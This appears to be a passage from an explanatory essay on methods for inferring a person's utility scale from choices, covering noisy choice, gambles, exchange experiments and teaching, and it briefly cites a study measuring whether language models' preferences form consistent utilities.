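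An experiment can test whether the two scales agree for a particular chooser. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues did this with language models in *Utility Engineering* (2025). They asked 23 models to choose between pairs of outcomes drawn from a set of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot. They used a version of Thurstone's method to turn the choice frequencies into utilities, then checked whether the utility of a lottery matched the average utility of its outcomes. The match was closer for larger models. This is evidence that the two scales can agree, but it doesn't show that they agree for people.

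Baccelli and Mongin prefer a third kind of scale, based on exchanges. In a 1955 example by Suppes and Winet, someone who owns a toaster and a floor waxer can trade the toaster for a waffle iron or the waxer for a blender. The choice shows which exchange is the bigger improvement. In the kitchen, the observer could give the person a coffee and a water, then offer to replace either the coffee with tea or the water with coffee. A perfect demonstrator would replace the water in case A, for a gain of 2 instead of 1, and the coffee in case B. This method requires no gambles or mistakes, but it assumes that having one drink doesn't change the value of the other. It also seems to have had little testing. In 1965, Luce and Suppes wrote that they knew of no experiments that had tried it.

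### What the observer has to know

Each method replaces the assumption of softmax noise with a different requirement:

| Source of information | What the observer needs |
|---|---|
| Softmax mistakes | β and the shape of the noise |
| Gambles | The probabilities as the person sees them, and how the person values risk |
| Designed environments | Control over what each action leads to |
| Added rewards | What the added reward is worth to the person |
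| Teaching | Knowledge that the person is teaching, and of how they do it |

Old records may be enough for the first two methods. A hospital's files could reveal a doctor's threshold if they contain enough borderline cases and enough detail to calculate the risks. Designing environments and adding rewards require an experiment, and teaching requires the person's cooperation.

Except for teaching, the methods for perfect demonstrators get their precision from choices between options of nearly equal value, such as a gamble close to the switching point or a patient close to the threshold. Real people are most likely to pick the worse option when the values are this close, so an observer will usually have to model their mistakes even when using gambles.
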